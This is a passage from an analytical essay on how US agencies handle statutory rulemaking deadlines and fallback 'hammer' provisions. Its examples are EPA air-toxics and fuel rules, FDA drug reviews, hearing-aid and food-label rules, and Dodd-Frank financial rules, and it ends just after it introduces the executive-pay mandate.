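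The EPA signed the last large batch of standards on 8 May 1990, the day of the deadline, and gave firms another three months to comply. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of the rule in *Chemical Waste Management v. EPA*. The EPA had let firms dilute certain corrosive or flammable wastes until they no longer burned or corroded, even if toxic chemicals remained in them. The judges held that Congress had required treatment to deal with the toxic chemicals too. They objected to the EPA's reading of the statute, which more time might not have changed. Congress partly reversed the ruling in 1996.

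Hammers seem to speed agencies up. The Congressional Research Service describes them as fairly effective, and more effective than ordinary deadlines, but warns that a tight date without extra money can distort an agency's other work. It cites a case study in which staff neglected other duties, passed decisions down to junior colleagues and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. Congress can also use a fallback other than a rule, as when it withheld part of the budget of certain agency offices until they issued a final rule. The Dodd-Frank Act included a fallback for mortgage lending.

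Section 112(j) of the Clean Air Act, added in 1990, is a milder fallback rule. If the EPA is more than 18 months late in setting air-toxics limits for an industry, each large plant in that industry must apply for a permit with its own limits. The permitting authority, usually a state agency, sets those limits case by case, based on its estimate of what the EPA would have required.

This fallback rule puts the burden on plants and state officials, who did not cause the delay, and the EPA has some control over how heavy that burden is. The agency missed the November 2000 deadline for many industries, so plants in those industries had to start applying for case-by-case limits in May 2002. Shortly before then, the EPA split the application in two, so that plants at first had to send only basic information. Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the change and won a shorter timetable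 for the second part. The threat of case-by-case limits worked, in that the EPA issued most of the missing standards before the full applications came due, though about three years after the statutory deadline. Few plants ever got a case-by-case limit.

Many of those standards were probably flawed. Courts have reviewed only about 8% of the EPA's 90 or so air-toxics rules, but environmental groups won nearly all the challenges they brought. The lack of court rulings against the other rules is therefore weak evidence that they were sound.

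### The industrial-boiler rule

In one of these cases, a judge made the EPA go ahead with a rule on industrial boilers after the agency said it was not ready. These boilers burn coal, wood and other fuels for heat and power, and emit mercury and other toxic pollutants. Sierra Club sued over the EPA's overdue air-toxics standards in 2001, and in March 2006 Judge Paul Friedman ordered the agency to finish them by June 2009. The EPA had already issued limits for large boilers in 2004, but the D.C. Circuit struck them down in 2007 and the agency had to start again.

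The EPA decided it needed new emissions data. White House approval for the data request took six to eight months. The agency then collected the data in two rounds, first asking plants for existing records and later ordering some of them to run tests. In June 2010 it published new proposals for large boilers, small boilers and commercial waste incinerators. Together, the proposals covered almost 200,000 boilers. Friedman had meanwhile extended the deadline several times, eventually to 21 January 2011, without objection from Sierra Club.

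The EPA received more than 4,800 comments, some with new data. In December 2010, this time over Sierra Club's objection, it asked for nearly 15 more months, until 13 April 2012, to publish revised proposals and take comments again. Failing that, it wanted until June 2011 to answer the comments it already had.

In *Sierra Club v. Jackson*, decided the day before the deadline, Judge Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the EPA one more month to finish rules that were already ten years late. He required the agency to prove that it could not finish on time even with "utmost diligence", and held that Congress wanted "substantively adequate regulations", even if they were not perfect. The EPA had not said that its drafts were inadequate, only that a second round of comments would make the final rules easier to defend in court. Friedman thought a second round might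 be good policy, but said that policy arguments "have no place" where Congress has set a date.

He also thought the EPA had caused many of its own problems. It could have asked the White House to speed up the data request but did not. It did not tell him how many of the 4,800 comments were significant enough to need an answer, or how many people were working on them. Sierra Club pointed out that the agency had recently dealt with about 19,000 individual comments on a greenhouse gas rule in four and a half months. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to answer every significant comment. Friedman accepted only that it could not do so by the next day, and moved the deadline to 21 February.

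The EPA signed the rules on 21 February 2011. The same day it signed *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants; Notice of Reconsideration* (2011), which listed 14 issues it meant to reopen, including its boiler categories, the dioxin limit and carbon monoxide monitoring. The EPA said the rules were reasonable and lawful, but that the public had not had a proper chance to comment on some changes made since the proposals. Sierra Club had suggested this procedure to Friedman as the alternative to more delay.

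Then, two days before the rules for large boilers and incinerators were due to take effect, the EPA suspended them indefinitely in *Industrial, Commercial, and Institutional Boilers and Process Heaters* (2011). It said that the court deadline had left it too little time to use some of the data it had received, and that thousands of plants were about to make investments they might not be able to undo. The EPA had estimated that the boiler rule would prevent between 2,500 and 6,500 premature deaths a year, and Sierra Club sued again. In this second case named *Sierra Club v. Jackson* (2012), Judge Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the EPA had the power to postpone the rules but had used it arbitrarily. He cancelled the suspension, which put the boiler rule in force while the EPA was rewriting it.

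The EPA published the revised version, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Major Sources*, in January 2013 and amended it again in 2015. Industry and environmental groups had filed 16 challenges to the original rule, and in 2016 the D.C. Circuit rejected most of their arguments but found 34 of the 202 limits invalid. It left those limits in place until the EPA corrected them in 2022. Of the 34 new limits, 28 were stricter and six looser, according to the EPA's *Final Amendments to Air Toxics Standards for Industrial, Commercial, and Institutional Boilers* (2022).

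The U.S. Sugar Corporation then challenged the 2022 rule, which classed every boiler built after June 2010 as "new". The company had spent $65 million on a boiler in Florida, finished in 2019, that met the strictest limits then in force, and under the rule it would have had to spend tens of millions more on refitting it. In *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that the new-boiler limits could apply only to boilers built after the EPA proposed those limits in 2020.

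The 2011 rule was premature on almost any definition. The EPA reopened it on the day it was signed, because of missing public comment and unused data, and substantially amended it within two years. Most of the limits survived in court, though, and the other 34 contained a mistake that haste does not explain. The EPA put a boiler in a fuel category if that fuel made up at least 10% of what it burned, but counted only boilers for which it made up at least 90% when calculating how clean the best ones were. The mistake was still in the 2013 rule, after two more years of work. The 2004 rule came out more than three years late and still lost in court entirely.

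It is less clear whether Friedman's refusal saved any time. The EPA had promised a better rule by April 2012 and did not finish one until January 2013, but it had missed many earlier dates and might well have missed that one. The refusal more clearly created uncertainty for boiler owners. For two years they had a rule that the EPA had said it would change, and for part of that time they could not be sure whether it was in force.

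### Late rules for fuel refiners

Late rules can also harm the firms they regulate, as happened under the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires refiners to blend ethanol and other renewable fuels into petrol and diesel. Congress set national volumes, and the EPA converts them into a percentage that each refiner must meet each year. Schmitter (2013) points out in *Going Back in Time* that a refiner cannot just follow the statute while it waits, because it does not know its share until the EPA announces the percentage.

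Congress expanded the programme in 2007 and told the EPA to update the rules in 2008. Refiners began 2010 under the old rules. The new ones took effect on 1 July, and the EPA applied them to the whole year, which raised the requirements for January to June after those months had ended. Refiners complained that a company could have imported diesel in February with no duty to report it, then discovered in July that the rules covered it.

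The refiners sued, objecting to the EPA's backdating of the fuel rule. *Brock v. Pierce County* allowed the agency to issue the rule late, but in 1988 the Supreme Court had held that agencies may not make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly allows it. Justice Scalia, in a separate opinion, suggested an exception for an agency that has missed a deadline by which its rules had to be in effect. The D.C. Circuit adopted that exception in 2010 and upheld the fuel rule, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

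Judge Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting when the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case, argued that the exception turns deadlines into requests and encourages slow administration. If an agency can backdate a rule, it has less reason to finish on time, and firms bear the cost of its lateness. Schmitter makes the main opposing argument, that if late rules could apply only to the future, a President who disliked a law could excuse an industry from it by having the agency miss the date. He would allow backdating where the statute implies that Congress wanted it. Brown's point is stronger for reporting duties, since nobody can go back and report a past shipment on time, than for an annual total, which a refiner may still be able to reach in the remaining months.

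The EPA repeatedly missed its deadlines. It set the percentages for 2014 in November 2015, almost a year after 2014 ended, and limited the harm by basing them on the renewable fuel the market had actually used. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit accepted this, on the condition that an agency issuing a late standard consider the hardship to firms and reduce it.

The EPA missed its deadline again for the 2026 renewable fuel volumes, which were due by the start of November 2024, fourteen months before the year began. It proposed them in June 2025, and refiners entered 2026 without a final rule. The statutory basis for deadline suits did not change in 2025 or 2026, even as the EPA, under Administrator Lee Zeldin, worked to weaken or repeal many existing rules. Consent decrees from earlier administrations still bind the agency unless a judge changes them, but they bind it only to dates. A plaintiff who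 forces an unwilling EPA to issue a rule may therefore get a weaker one than it wanted.

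## Drug, device and food rules at the FDA

The effects of haste are easier to test in the FDA's drug reviews than in the studies of rulemaking, partly because a bad approval often leads to a new warning or a withdrawal years later.

### The drug-review clock

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies a fee for each application. The agency spends the money on reviewers and in return commits to target dates. By 2008 it was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for drugs it considered a priority. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

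No law requires the FDA to meet its target dates. The dates still matter because the fees lapse unless Congress renews them every five years, and the FDA would have to defend its record at renewal if it kept missing its targets.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a study in the New England Journal of Medicine, looked at drugs whose active ingredient was new to the American market. They compared the drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the target date with those it approved at any other time, and checked what happened to each group afterwards. These were the results as first published:

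| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before the date, compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer drops at least one dosage form | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because the FDA approves few such drugs each year and withdrawals are rare. The study also found that once the target dates existed, approvals clustered in the weeks just before them.

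The FDA objected almost at once. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal, and FDA staff then disputed the data in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his co-authors published corrected figures but kept their conclusion. The table's figures are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Another, innocent explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are more likely to cause trouble later. If that were the only reason, drugs approved after the target date should have done worst, because they took longest. The comparison group included those drugs, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the group also included quick approvals of easy drugs.

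In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before the deadline. Their data on the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested that the deadline cuts short the last stage of deliberation. Cohen, Gurun and Li studied informal deadlines in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021). They found that drug regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of a month and before national holidays, and that patients report more serious harm from drugs approved at those times. Difficult applications seem unlikely to cluster before Christmas, so they are a less likely explanation for this result than for the earlier ones.

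These findings concern drug approvals, which differ from rules. A reviewer can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, but an agency that owes a rule can meet its deadline only by issuing one. A mistaken approval affects one product, and the FDA can add a warning to its label. To correct a mistaken rule, the agency usually has to repeat notice and comment while every firm in the industry complies with the existing rule. However, public comment on a proposed rule may catch errors that a reviewer working alone would miss. The drug studies therefore don't show how often hurried rules will be bad, but they make it more plausible that officials with a fixed date leave the decision until just before it and lose the chance for a final round of argument.

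Under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA has begun a pilot that aims to cut the review time for selected drugs to one to two months, according to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*. Any effect on safety will take years to measure, since withdrawals and new warnings usually come well after approval.

### National licences for drug wholesalers

The FDA has been much less punctual in issuing rules than in reviewing drugs. In November 2013 Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines away from patients. The act requires manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies to trace prescription drugs as they change hands. It also covers the licensing of wholesalers and of third-party logistics providers, which store and ship drugs without owning them. The states license these firms, and the FDA describes their requirements as a patchwork that varies significantly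 from one state to the next. Congress wanted a uniform standard and gave the agency two years, until November 2015, to write it.

The FDA published its proposed rule on wholesaler licensing on 4 February 2022, more than six years after the deadline (Epstein Becker Green, *FDA Releases Proposed Rule on National Standards for Drug Wholesaler Licensure*). It extended the comment period by three months, to September 2022. Very little happened in public after that. In September 2025, the *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) of HHS, the FDA's parent department, listed the rule among "long-term actions" and projected a final version for May 2027. The FDA was still working on the rule in February 2026, when it asked for comments on the paperwork for outside organisations that would help license and inspect wholesalers (FDA, 2026). The rule was still unfinished in September 2026.

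Wholesalers would have two years to comply after the final rule. If the FDA issues it on the projected date, the national standard will apply to them from about May 2029, thirteen and a half years after the statutory deadline.

The statute also preempts state licensing law, which could have made the delay much more harmful. From the day of enactment, it barred states from keeping licensing standards that conflict with the federal ones. Because no federal standards existed, a literal reading might have left states unsure whether they could license wholesalers at all, but in practice they continued to do so. The proposal would preempt state requirements only once the federal ones take effect, two years after the final rule for wholesalers and one year after it for logistics firms.

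The FDA had earlier suggested that states could set stricter requirements than the federal ones, but its proposal would not allow this, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Drug Distributor Licensing Plan Preempts Potentially Stricter State Rules*.

*Decoding DSCSA* (2024), by IQVIA, a health data company that sells compliance services, reported that some states had begun to update their requirements to match the proposed rule without waiting for the final version. A proposed rule has no legal force, and these states may have to amend their requirements again if the FDA changes the text. Kala Shankle, who handles regulatory affairs at the Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the wholesalers' trade association, told Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) that preemption was the main open question. Firms still do not know whether the federal standard will be a minimum, a maximum or something in between,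 or what will happen to the licences they already hold.

Firms have borne the most obvious burden so far, because state licences have stayed in force and a national distributor must keep up with many sets of state requirements. The licences have also given patients some protection throughout, although a wholesaler in a lenient state faces weaker checks than Congress intended.

Congress handled drug tracing differently, barring the states from running their own systems from the day the act became law. That ended a California law that would have started phasing in electronic tracing in 2015. The federal replacement began with simpler records and did not require full electronic tracing of individual packages until November 2023. The FDA then gave the industry another year. It later gave small pharmacies until 27 November 2026, according to *Most distributors met DSCSA requirements by August*,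 from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. The statute itself imposes these duties, so the later delays were not caused by a missing FDA rule. They happened because pharmacies and their suppliers were not ready.

### Over-the-counter hearing aids

A missing FDA rule kept over-the-counter hearing aids off the market. Hearing aids were expensive, and because of federal and state restrictions, most buyers went through an audiologist or a licensed dealer. In 2016 a report from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended a category of hearing aids that adults with mild or moderate hearing loss could buy without a professional. In August 2017 Congress ordered the FDA to create that category.

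The statute set two deadlines. The FDA had to publish a proposed rule by 18 August 2020 and issue the final rule within 180 days after comments on the proposal closed.

The FDA missed the first deadline by fourteen months. HearingTracker's *FDA Final OTC Hearing Aid Rules Move Forward from OMB* attributes the delay to the pandemic, the backlog that followed and the difficulty of fitting a national rule around state laws on selling hearing aids. The pandemic is a reasonable excuse for 2020, when the FDA was also reviewing tests and vaccines, but it does not explain why the agency had published nothing in the two and a half years before that.

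No court sped up the rule. In October 2020 two senators wrote to the FDA commissioner about the missed deadline (Oakes, 2020, *Statutory deadline for OTC hearing aid rule missed by FDA*). Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Grassley, who had sponsored the original bill, pressed the agency repeatedly. The rule still disappeared from the health department's published agenda in 2021 (HearingTracker, *OTC Hearing Aids May Be Delayed Until at Least Mid-2022*).

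President Biden revived it that July with an executive order that set a November date for the proposal. The White House began its review in August and finished on 1 October, as Wang reported in *OMB Finishes Reviewing FDA's Proposed OTC Hearing Aid Rule*, and the FDA published the proposal later that month. The order led to a proposal in about three months, after the statute had failed to produce one in four years, although FDA staff had presumably drafted much of the rule already.

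The FDA came much closer to meeting the second deadline. After dealing with nearly 1,100 comments, it issued the final rule in August 2022, about a month late. By then Congress was losing patience, and a pending bill would have given the agency 30 days from enactment to finish. FDA Law Blog's *'Til I Hear It From Congress* remarks that the bill only repeated what Congress had ordered in 2017. Koblitz (2022), in *Papa Can You Hear Me*, praised the agency for finishing before the bill could pass.

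A relative deadline may be easier to meet because it starts only after the agency has proposed a rule and received comments, but it never starts if the agency proposes nothing. In this case, attention from the White House and Congress also helped.

Working quickly does not seem to have made the rule worse. The comments led to real changes, including a stricter safety limit. FDA's *Medical Devices; Ear, Nose, and Throat Devices; Establishing Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (2022) lowered the maximum loudness from the proposed 115 decibels to 111, or from 120 to 117 for devices that automatically dampen loud sounds. The only sign of haste was a technicality about notice to Congress. Major rules must wait 60 days after Congress receives them, but GAO (2022) noted that Congress received this one on 22 August, 56 days before its start date of 17 October.

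In the meantime people could buy some products, but the market was muddled. Since late 2016 the FDA had declined to enforce its requirement that adults get a medical evaluation, or sign a waiver, before buying most hearing aids, but state restrictions on who could sell them remained. Electronics firms sold "personal sound amplifiers", which can use similar technology, but could not market them for hearing loss. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, published a voluntary performance standard for these products in 2017, but no regulator enforced it. Bose got individual permission in 2018 for a hearing aid that users could adjust themselves, but did not start selling it until 2021, at first in only a few states.

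This was a weak form of interim self-governance. Firms had a standard to follow, but buyers could not easily tell a good amplifier from a bad one, and companies had no general route to sell a real hearing aid over the counter. The delay mostly hurt people who could not afford a conventional hearing aid. If the FDA had met both deadlines, allowing 90 days for comments, the new category would have been available to them about fifteen months earlier.

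### The food-label hammer

The FDA's most successful deadline was one that Congress set in 1990, with an automatic consequence if the agency missed it. The *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* required most packaged food to carry a nutrition label and restricted the health claims that companies could print on it. It gave the FDA 12 months to propose the detailed rules and 24 months to finish them. Under the law's "hammer" provision, the proposals would become the final rules if the FDA had not finished by 8 November 1992.

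This fallback differs from the landfill ban in the hazardous-waste law in two ways. Congress did not have to write a strict rule of its own, because the FDA's draft would take effect. The main threat was to everyone who wanted that draft changed, including food companies and other parts of the government, since the agency would get the rules it had proposed.

The FDA published the main proposals on 27 November 1991, nineteen days late. Over the next year it held three public hearings, received more than 40,000 comments and worked on over 20 rules. The Agriculture Department, which regulates labels on meat and poultry, fought the health department over what the new label should show, and the dispute went up to President George H. W. Bush. It was still unresolved at the deadline of 8 November 1992, so the proposals became final by default.

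On 2 December 1992 the health department announced an agreement. In *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), published on 6 January, the FDA issued complete rules based on the comments and revoked the default ones. The default rules had existed for 59 days, and no company had been required to comply with them yet.

The FDA had to justify revoking a final rule without first proposing to do so, and it claimed good cause. It argued that asking for comments would take months, and that companies might print labels to match the default rules and then have to reprint them. Keeping the default rules would also have wasted a year of public comments that, in the agency's view, had improved the rules. The FDA still allowed 30 days for comments on technical errors. It also moved the date for applying the nutrition-label rules to May 1994, because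 food companies had shown that they needed more time. The rules for health claims took effect in May 1993, a date the FDA had no power to postpone.

The agency wrote that the hammer had "fully achieved its important purpose". It had an interest in thinking so, but Magill, a law professor, reached a similar view in a study of the episode, *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (1995). Magill found that the hammer pushed officials to settle the main issues and considerably strengthened the FDA's position against both the food industry and the rest of the executive branch. This makes sense because an official at another department who blocked the final rules could not preserve the old labels and would only put the FDA's draft into force.

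By the usual test, the default rules were premature, since the FDA replaced them after 59 days. But they did little harm because companies did not have to comply immediately. If Congress had required immediate compliance, those 59 days would have been expensive.

The food-label hammer works only if the agency has already proposed a rule. The FDA took more than eight years to propose its wholesaler standards and four to propose its hearing-aid rule, so a hammer with the same wording would have had nothing to put into force when those deadlines passed. It helps when an agency cannot finish a rule or when others are obstructing it, but does much less when the agency has not begun.

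Congress took a gentler approach to raw fruit, vegetables and fish. Retailers would follow voluntary guidelines covering the 20 most popular items of each kind, and the FDA would check whether enough of them did. If not, it had to propose mandatory rules for the whole industry, which would become final by default after six months. The weak point is the definition of "enough", which the FDA set at 60% of the stores it sampled. A consumer and two public-interest groups sued, arguing in effect that this was too lenient, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sided with the agency in *Arent v. Shalala* (1994).

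Congress used the food-label hammer again for dietary supplements, with less success. A 1992 law barred the FDA from applying the new labelling rules to vitamins and similar products for about a year. If the agency did not issue final rules by 31 December 1993, its June 1993 proposals would become final. An FDA official publicly promised to meet the deadline, according to The Tan Sheet, a trade newsletter. The final rules appeared in the Federal Register on 4 January 1994. In October 1994 Congress passed a new supplement law with different labelling requirements, and the FDA announced that it would not enforce its rules on supplement labels until after 1996.

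## The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and President Obama signed it on 21 July 2010. It covers banks, mortgages, derivatives, credit ratings and executive pay, and it leaves most of the detail to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell tracked the Act's rulemaking and counted 398 required rules, 280 of them with fixed deadlines. Many of those deadlines fell on or before the Act's first anniversary.

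The three main bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) had to issue 135 of the rules, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, had to issue 95. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a smaller agency that oversees futures, had to issue 60, and other agencies the remaining 108. These totals count some rules more than once. According to Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2015), the firm counted a joint rule once for each agency that had to issue it, because that best reflected the work for agency staff.

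### What the missed-deadline figures measure

Davis Polk's figures became the usual measure of how the Act was going. By the end of 2011, Compliance Week reported, regulators had missed 149 of the 200 deadlines that had passed. Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012) and its successors allow a comparison over time:

| Date of count | Deadlines passed | Counted as missed | Share |
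|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | 200 | 149 | 74.5% |
| July 2012 | 221 | 136 | 61.5% |
| July 2013 | 279 | 172 | 61.6% |
| July 2014 | 280 | 127 | 45.4% |
| December 2014 | 277 | 101 | 36.5% |
| July 2016 | 271 | 61 | 22.5% |

The firm's missed-deadline numbers fell because it counted a deadline as missed only while the rule was unfinished. Once the agency issued the rule, however late, the firm moved it to the "final" column. This definition appears in InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011).

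Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2014), published that September, counts deadlines as met even when the final rules were late. No deadline had passed since mid-July, but agencies had issued two late rules that satisfied twelve of the Act's requirements. The number of missed deadlines therefore fell from 127 to 115, and the number "met with finalized rules" rose from 153 to 165.

The table therefore records the backlog and understates how often agencies were late, but it does allow a minimum estimate. Regulators had missed 149 deadlines by the end of 2011. Between July 2012 and July 2013, 58 more deadlines passed and the backlog grew by 36, so regulators must have missed at least 36 of the 58. In total, they missed at least 185 of 280 deadlines, or about two thirds, allowing for small changes in how the firm classified the rules. Atherley's separate count gave nearly the same rate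 for 2011 deadlines.

The true figure was probably higher. InvestmentNews reported that by the first anniversary the SEC, the CFTC and the bank regulators had finished 30 of the 143 rules then due, all 30 of them late. The reporter may have misread the firm's categories, but if not, these agencies missed every deadline in the first year.

### Why the agencies ran late

The simplest reason agencies missed deadlines was that so many rules were due at once. Davis Polk expected agencies to have missed 131 deadlines by the Act's first anniversary, 105 of which had fallen in the previous three weeks. David Tittsworth, who ran a trade association for investment advisers, told InvestmentNews that meeting them all would have been a miracle. Barney Frank, one of the Act's two main authors, pointed out that agencies faced no penalty for being late.

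Agencies seem to have finished the easier rules first. Morrison & Foerster, another law firm, concluded in July 2011 that most of the finished rules did not deal with the core risks to the financial system. That fits Bertelli and Doherty's account, in which managers rank mandated rules by feasibility.

Some staff time also went to rules that the regulators did not want. Michael Dunn, a CFTC commissioner, complained that one rule was "a sideshow" that had diverted people and money from preventing another crisis. He voted for it anyway, and his reasons later mattered in court.

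Joint rulemaking caused some of the longest delays. When several agencies must issue the same rule, any one of them can hold it up. The Act required six agencies to make firms that bundle loans into securities keep some of the risk. The rule was due in April 2011, but the agencies issued it in late 2014. The CFTC, which could write most of its rules alone, had 9 of its 54 rules with deadlines overdue by the end of 2014, compared with 27 of 76 at the SEC and 29 of 90 at the bank regulators. Joint rules probably explain part of that gap, though the agencies also differed in their leadership and in how hard their rules were to write.

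Regulators also had to worry about judges who wanted better economic analysis, and the SEC lost an important case over this, *Business Roundtable*, on 22 July 2011, one day after the Act's first anniversary. The SEC had already missed 54 deadlines by then, so the ruling didn't cause those delays, but it may well have slowed later rules.

### Two rules that lost in court

*Business Roundtable* concerned the election of company directors. The existing board normally nominates the candidates, and a shareholder who wants a rival candidate must pay for a separate campaign. The SEC's rule required companies to put certain shareholders' nominees on the ordinary ballot. To qualify, shareholders had to have held at least 3% of the votes for three years. The SEC adopted the rule in August 2010 by three votes to two, and two business groups sued.

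In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down because the SEC had not properly assessed its economic effects. The SEC had speculated that directors might choose not to oppose shareholders' nominees and had not estimated the cost of opposing them, although a commenter had reported that recent contests at larger companies cost between $4 million and $14 million. The judges called one of the SEC's reasons for covering mutual funds "unutterably mindless". They also found that the SEC had assumed shareholders would use the rule often when counting benefits but rarely when counting costs.

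The SEC's rule failed for missing analysis, but a statutory deadline did not cause the failure. The SEC had proposed the rule in 2009, before Dodd-Frank was passed, and the Act only confirmed that it could issue one. The SEC's habits of analysis were a more likely cause than haste, since the judges noted that it had "failed once again" after losing on similar grounds in 2005 and 2010.

The SEC did not try again. But it had also changed another rule to let shareholders propose ballot access at individual companies, and nobody challenged that change. Most large American companies later adopted ballot access in their own bylaws, usually on terms close to the SEC's. These bylaws, enforced by shareholders' votes, replaced the missing SEC rule. Ballotpedia's *Business Roundtable v. SEC* cites a 2016 study that found the SEC's economic analyses improved after this and similar rulings.

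The deadlines mattered more for the CFTC's position limits. A position limit caps how many contracts one trader may hold in a commodity such as oil or wheat, to prevent speculation from distorting the price. The CFTC could already set limits where it found them necessary. Dodd-Frank provided that it "shall" set them "as appropriate", within 180 days for energy and metals and 270 days for farm products. The agency published its proposal in January 2011, days after the first deadline, and adopted limits for 28 commodities that October, six months after the second.

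The vote was three to two. Dunn, who cast the deciding vote, said nobody had shown him reliable evidence that excessive speculation was harming the market or that limits would help. He had earlier feared that they were "a cure for a disease that does not exist". But he believed Congress had required them, saying, "The law is clear, and I will follow the law." The CFTC also stated in the rule that Congress had left it no choice and wanted it to act quickly.

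Two financial trade associations sued, and in *International Swaps and Derivatives Association v. United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2012) Judge Robert Wilkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck the rule down two weeks before traders had to comply with it. He found the statute ambiguous about whether it required limits in every case or only where the CFTC first found them necessary. Because the CFTC had treated the text as clear, it had never used its expertise to choose between these readings. Wilkins sent the rule back to the agency without choosing one himself.

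The deadlines contributed to the error by affecting how the agency read the law, not by rushing the staff, who had already missed both dates. The CFTC argued in court that Congress would not have set such short deadlines if it had wanted the agency to study each commodity first. A tight deadline can thus lead an agency to believe Congress has already excused it from gathering evidence, and leave it with a rule it cannot defend.

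Replacing the rule took eight years. The CFTC published new proposals in 2013, 2016 and 2020 and adopted a final rule in October 2020, again by three to two, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. In the meantime, the older federal limits on some farm products stayed in force, and the futures exchanges set limits or reporting thresholds for other commodities under the CFTC's supervision.

### Swaps: old law in place of new rules

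The Act's swaps provisions show how regulators can fill a gap when duties take effect before the rules do. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments tied to, for example, an interest rate or the price of oil. Before 2010, federal statute exempted most swaps from CFTC oversight. Dodd-Frank repealed the exemptions and required dealers to register, report trades and send standard contracts through clearing houses, which stand between the two sides and absorb the loss if one defaults.

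Congress had expected that some rules might be late, so any provision that needed a rule would take effect no earlier than 60 days after the agency published the rule. Everything else, including the repeal of the old exemptions, would apply from 16 July 2011. By contrast, the stablecoin law of 2025 takes effect on the earlier of two dates, whether or not the rules are ready.

Many of the provisions that needed no rule to take effect used terms such as "swap" and "swap dealer", which the CFTC and the SEC had to define together. By July 2011 the agencies had proposed definitions but not adopted them. Firms were about to become subject to duties without knowing exactly who or what those duties covered, and trades that had been lawful for years might suddenly have become unlawful.

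Two days before the date, the CFTC granted temporary exemptions. It suspended the provisions that relied on the unfinished definitions, to the extent that they applied to swaps. It also let most trades covered by the old exemptions continue on similar terms. Its powers against fraud and manipulation stayed in force, as did a list of provisions it saw no reason to delay. The relief would last until the definitions took effect or 31 December 2011, whichever came first. That December a second order extended the relief to July 2012, and the CFTC announced another extension just before it ran out (CFTC, 2012).

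The CFTC thought it might lack the power to exempt firms from a few of the provisions, so its staff issued a no-action letter. In such a letter, staff say they will not recommend enforcement if a firm breaks a particular duty for a time. This is weaker than an exemption because the duty remains in the law.

The SEC did much the same for the smaller class of swaps based on individual securities. The official in charge said the goal was to preserve the earlier legal framework until the rules were complete (SEC, 2011). The agency also protected contracts from being voided for breaking one of the new requirements. Two weeks later it added an interim final rule so that these swaps could continue to trade and clear as before.

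These measures prevented serious confusion, and it is hard to see what else the agencies could have done by then. But they also left a market that Congress considered dangerous operating largely under private contracts. Many of these used standard forms from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the trade body that sued over position limits. The agencies issued the joint definitions in 2012, and the CFTC's main rules for dealers followed soon afterwards, but the SEC's did not apply until late 2021. The Act let the agencies exempt firms while they prepared, and nothing in it required the agencies to end the exemptions.

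### Mortgage rules with a fallback

Congress set a stricter deadline for mortgage rules. The Act required lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith check that a borrower could repay a home loan, and it restricted how lenders could pay the people who sold the loans. A new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), took over writing the rules on 21 July 2011 and had 18 months to issue final versions. It could then give lenders up to a year to comply. Any section still without rules on 21 January 2013 would take effect automatically that day.

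This was a hammer provision, though a milder one than the landfill ban in the hazardous-waste law. If the agency had missed the deadline, lenders would have had to obey the statute's own text at once, risking lawsuits from borrowers without knowing what counted as a good-faith check.

The bureau issued the main rules between 10 and 20 January 2013, and most of them took effect a year later. It had some advantages besides the statutory hammer. The Federal Reserve had already proposed a version of the repayment rule in 2011, and a single director could approve the final text.

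The rules showed signs of haste. The bureau proposed changes to the repayment rule for small lenders on the day it issued the rule, and it amended the mortgage rules several more times before they took effect. Most of the changes were clarifications or adjustments, and they did limited harm because lenders still had months to prepare. As with the FDA's food labels, a compliance date well after the rule's release gave the bureau time to correct it.

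The bureau also avoided part of the automatic fallback. Not all of its new disclosure forms were ready, so in November 2012 it temporarily exempted lenders from several disclosure duties that would otherwise have applied in January 2013. The new combined form came into use in October 2015. A fallback does less to enforce a deadline if the agency that must meet the deadline can suspend the fallback.

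### Executive pay: fifteen years without a rule

Section 956 of the Act has no fallback if regulators miss its deadline. It ordered six agencies (the three bank regulators, the SEC, the National Credit Union Administration and the Federal Housing Finance Agency) to prohibit bonuses and similar pay that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies had to issue joint regulations or guidelines by 21 April 2011.

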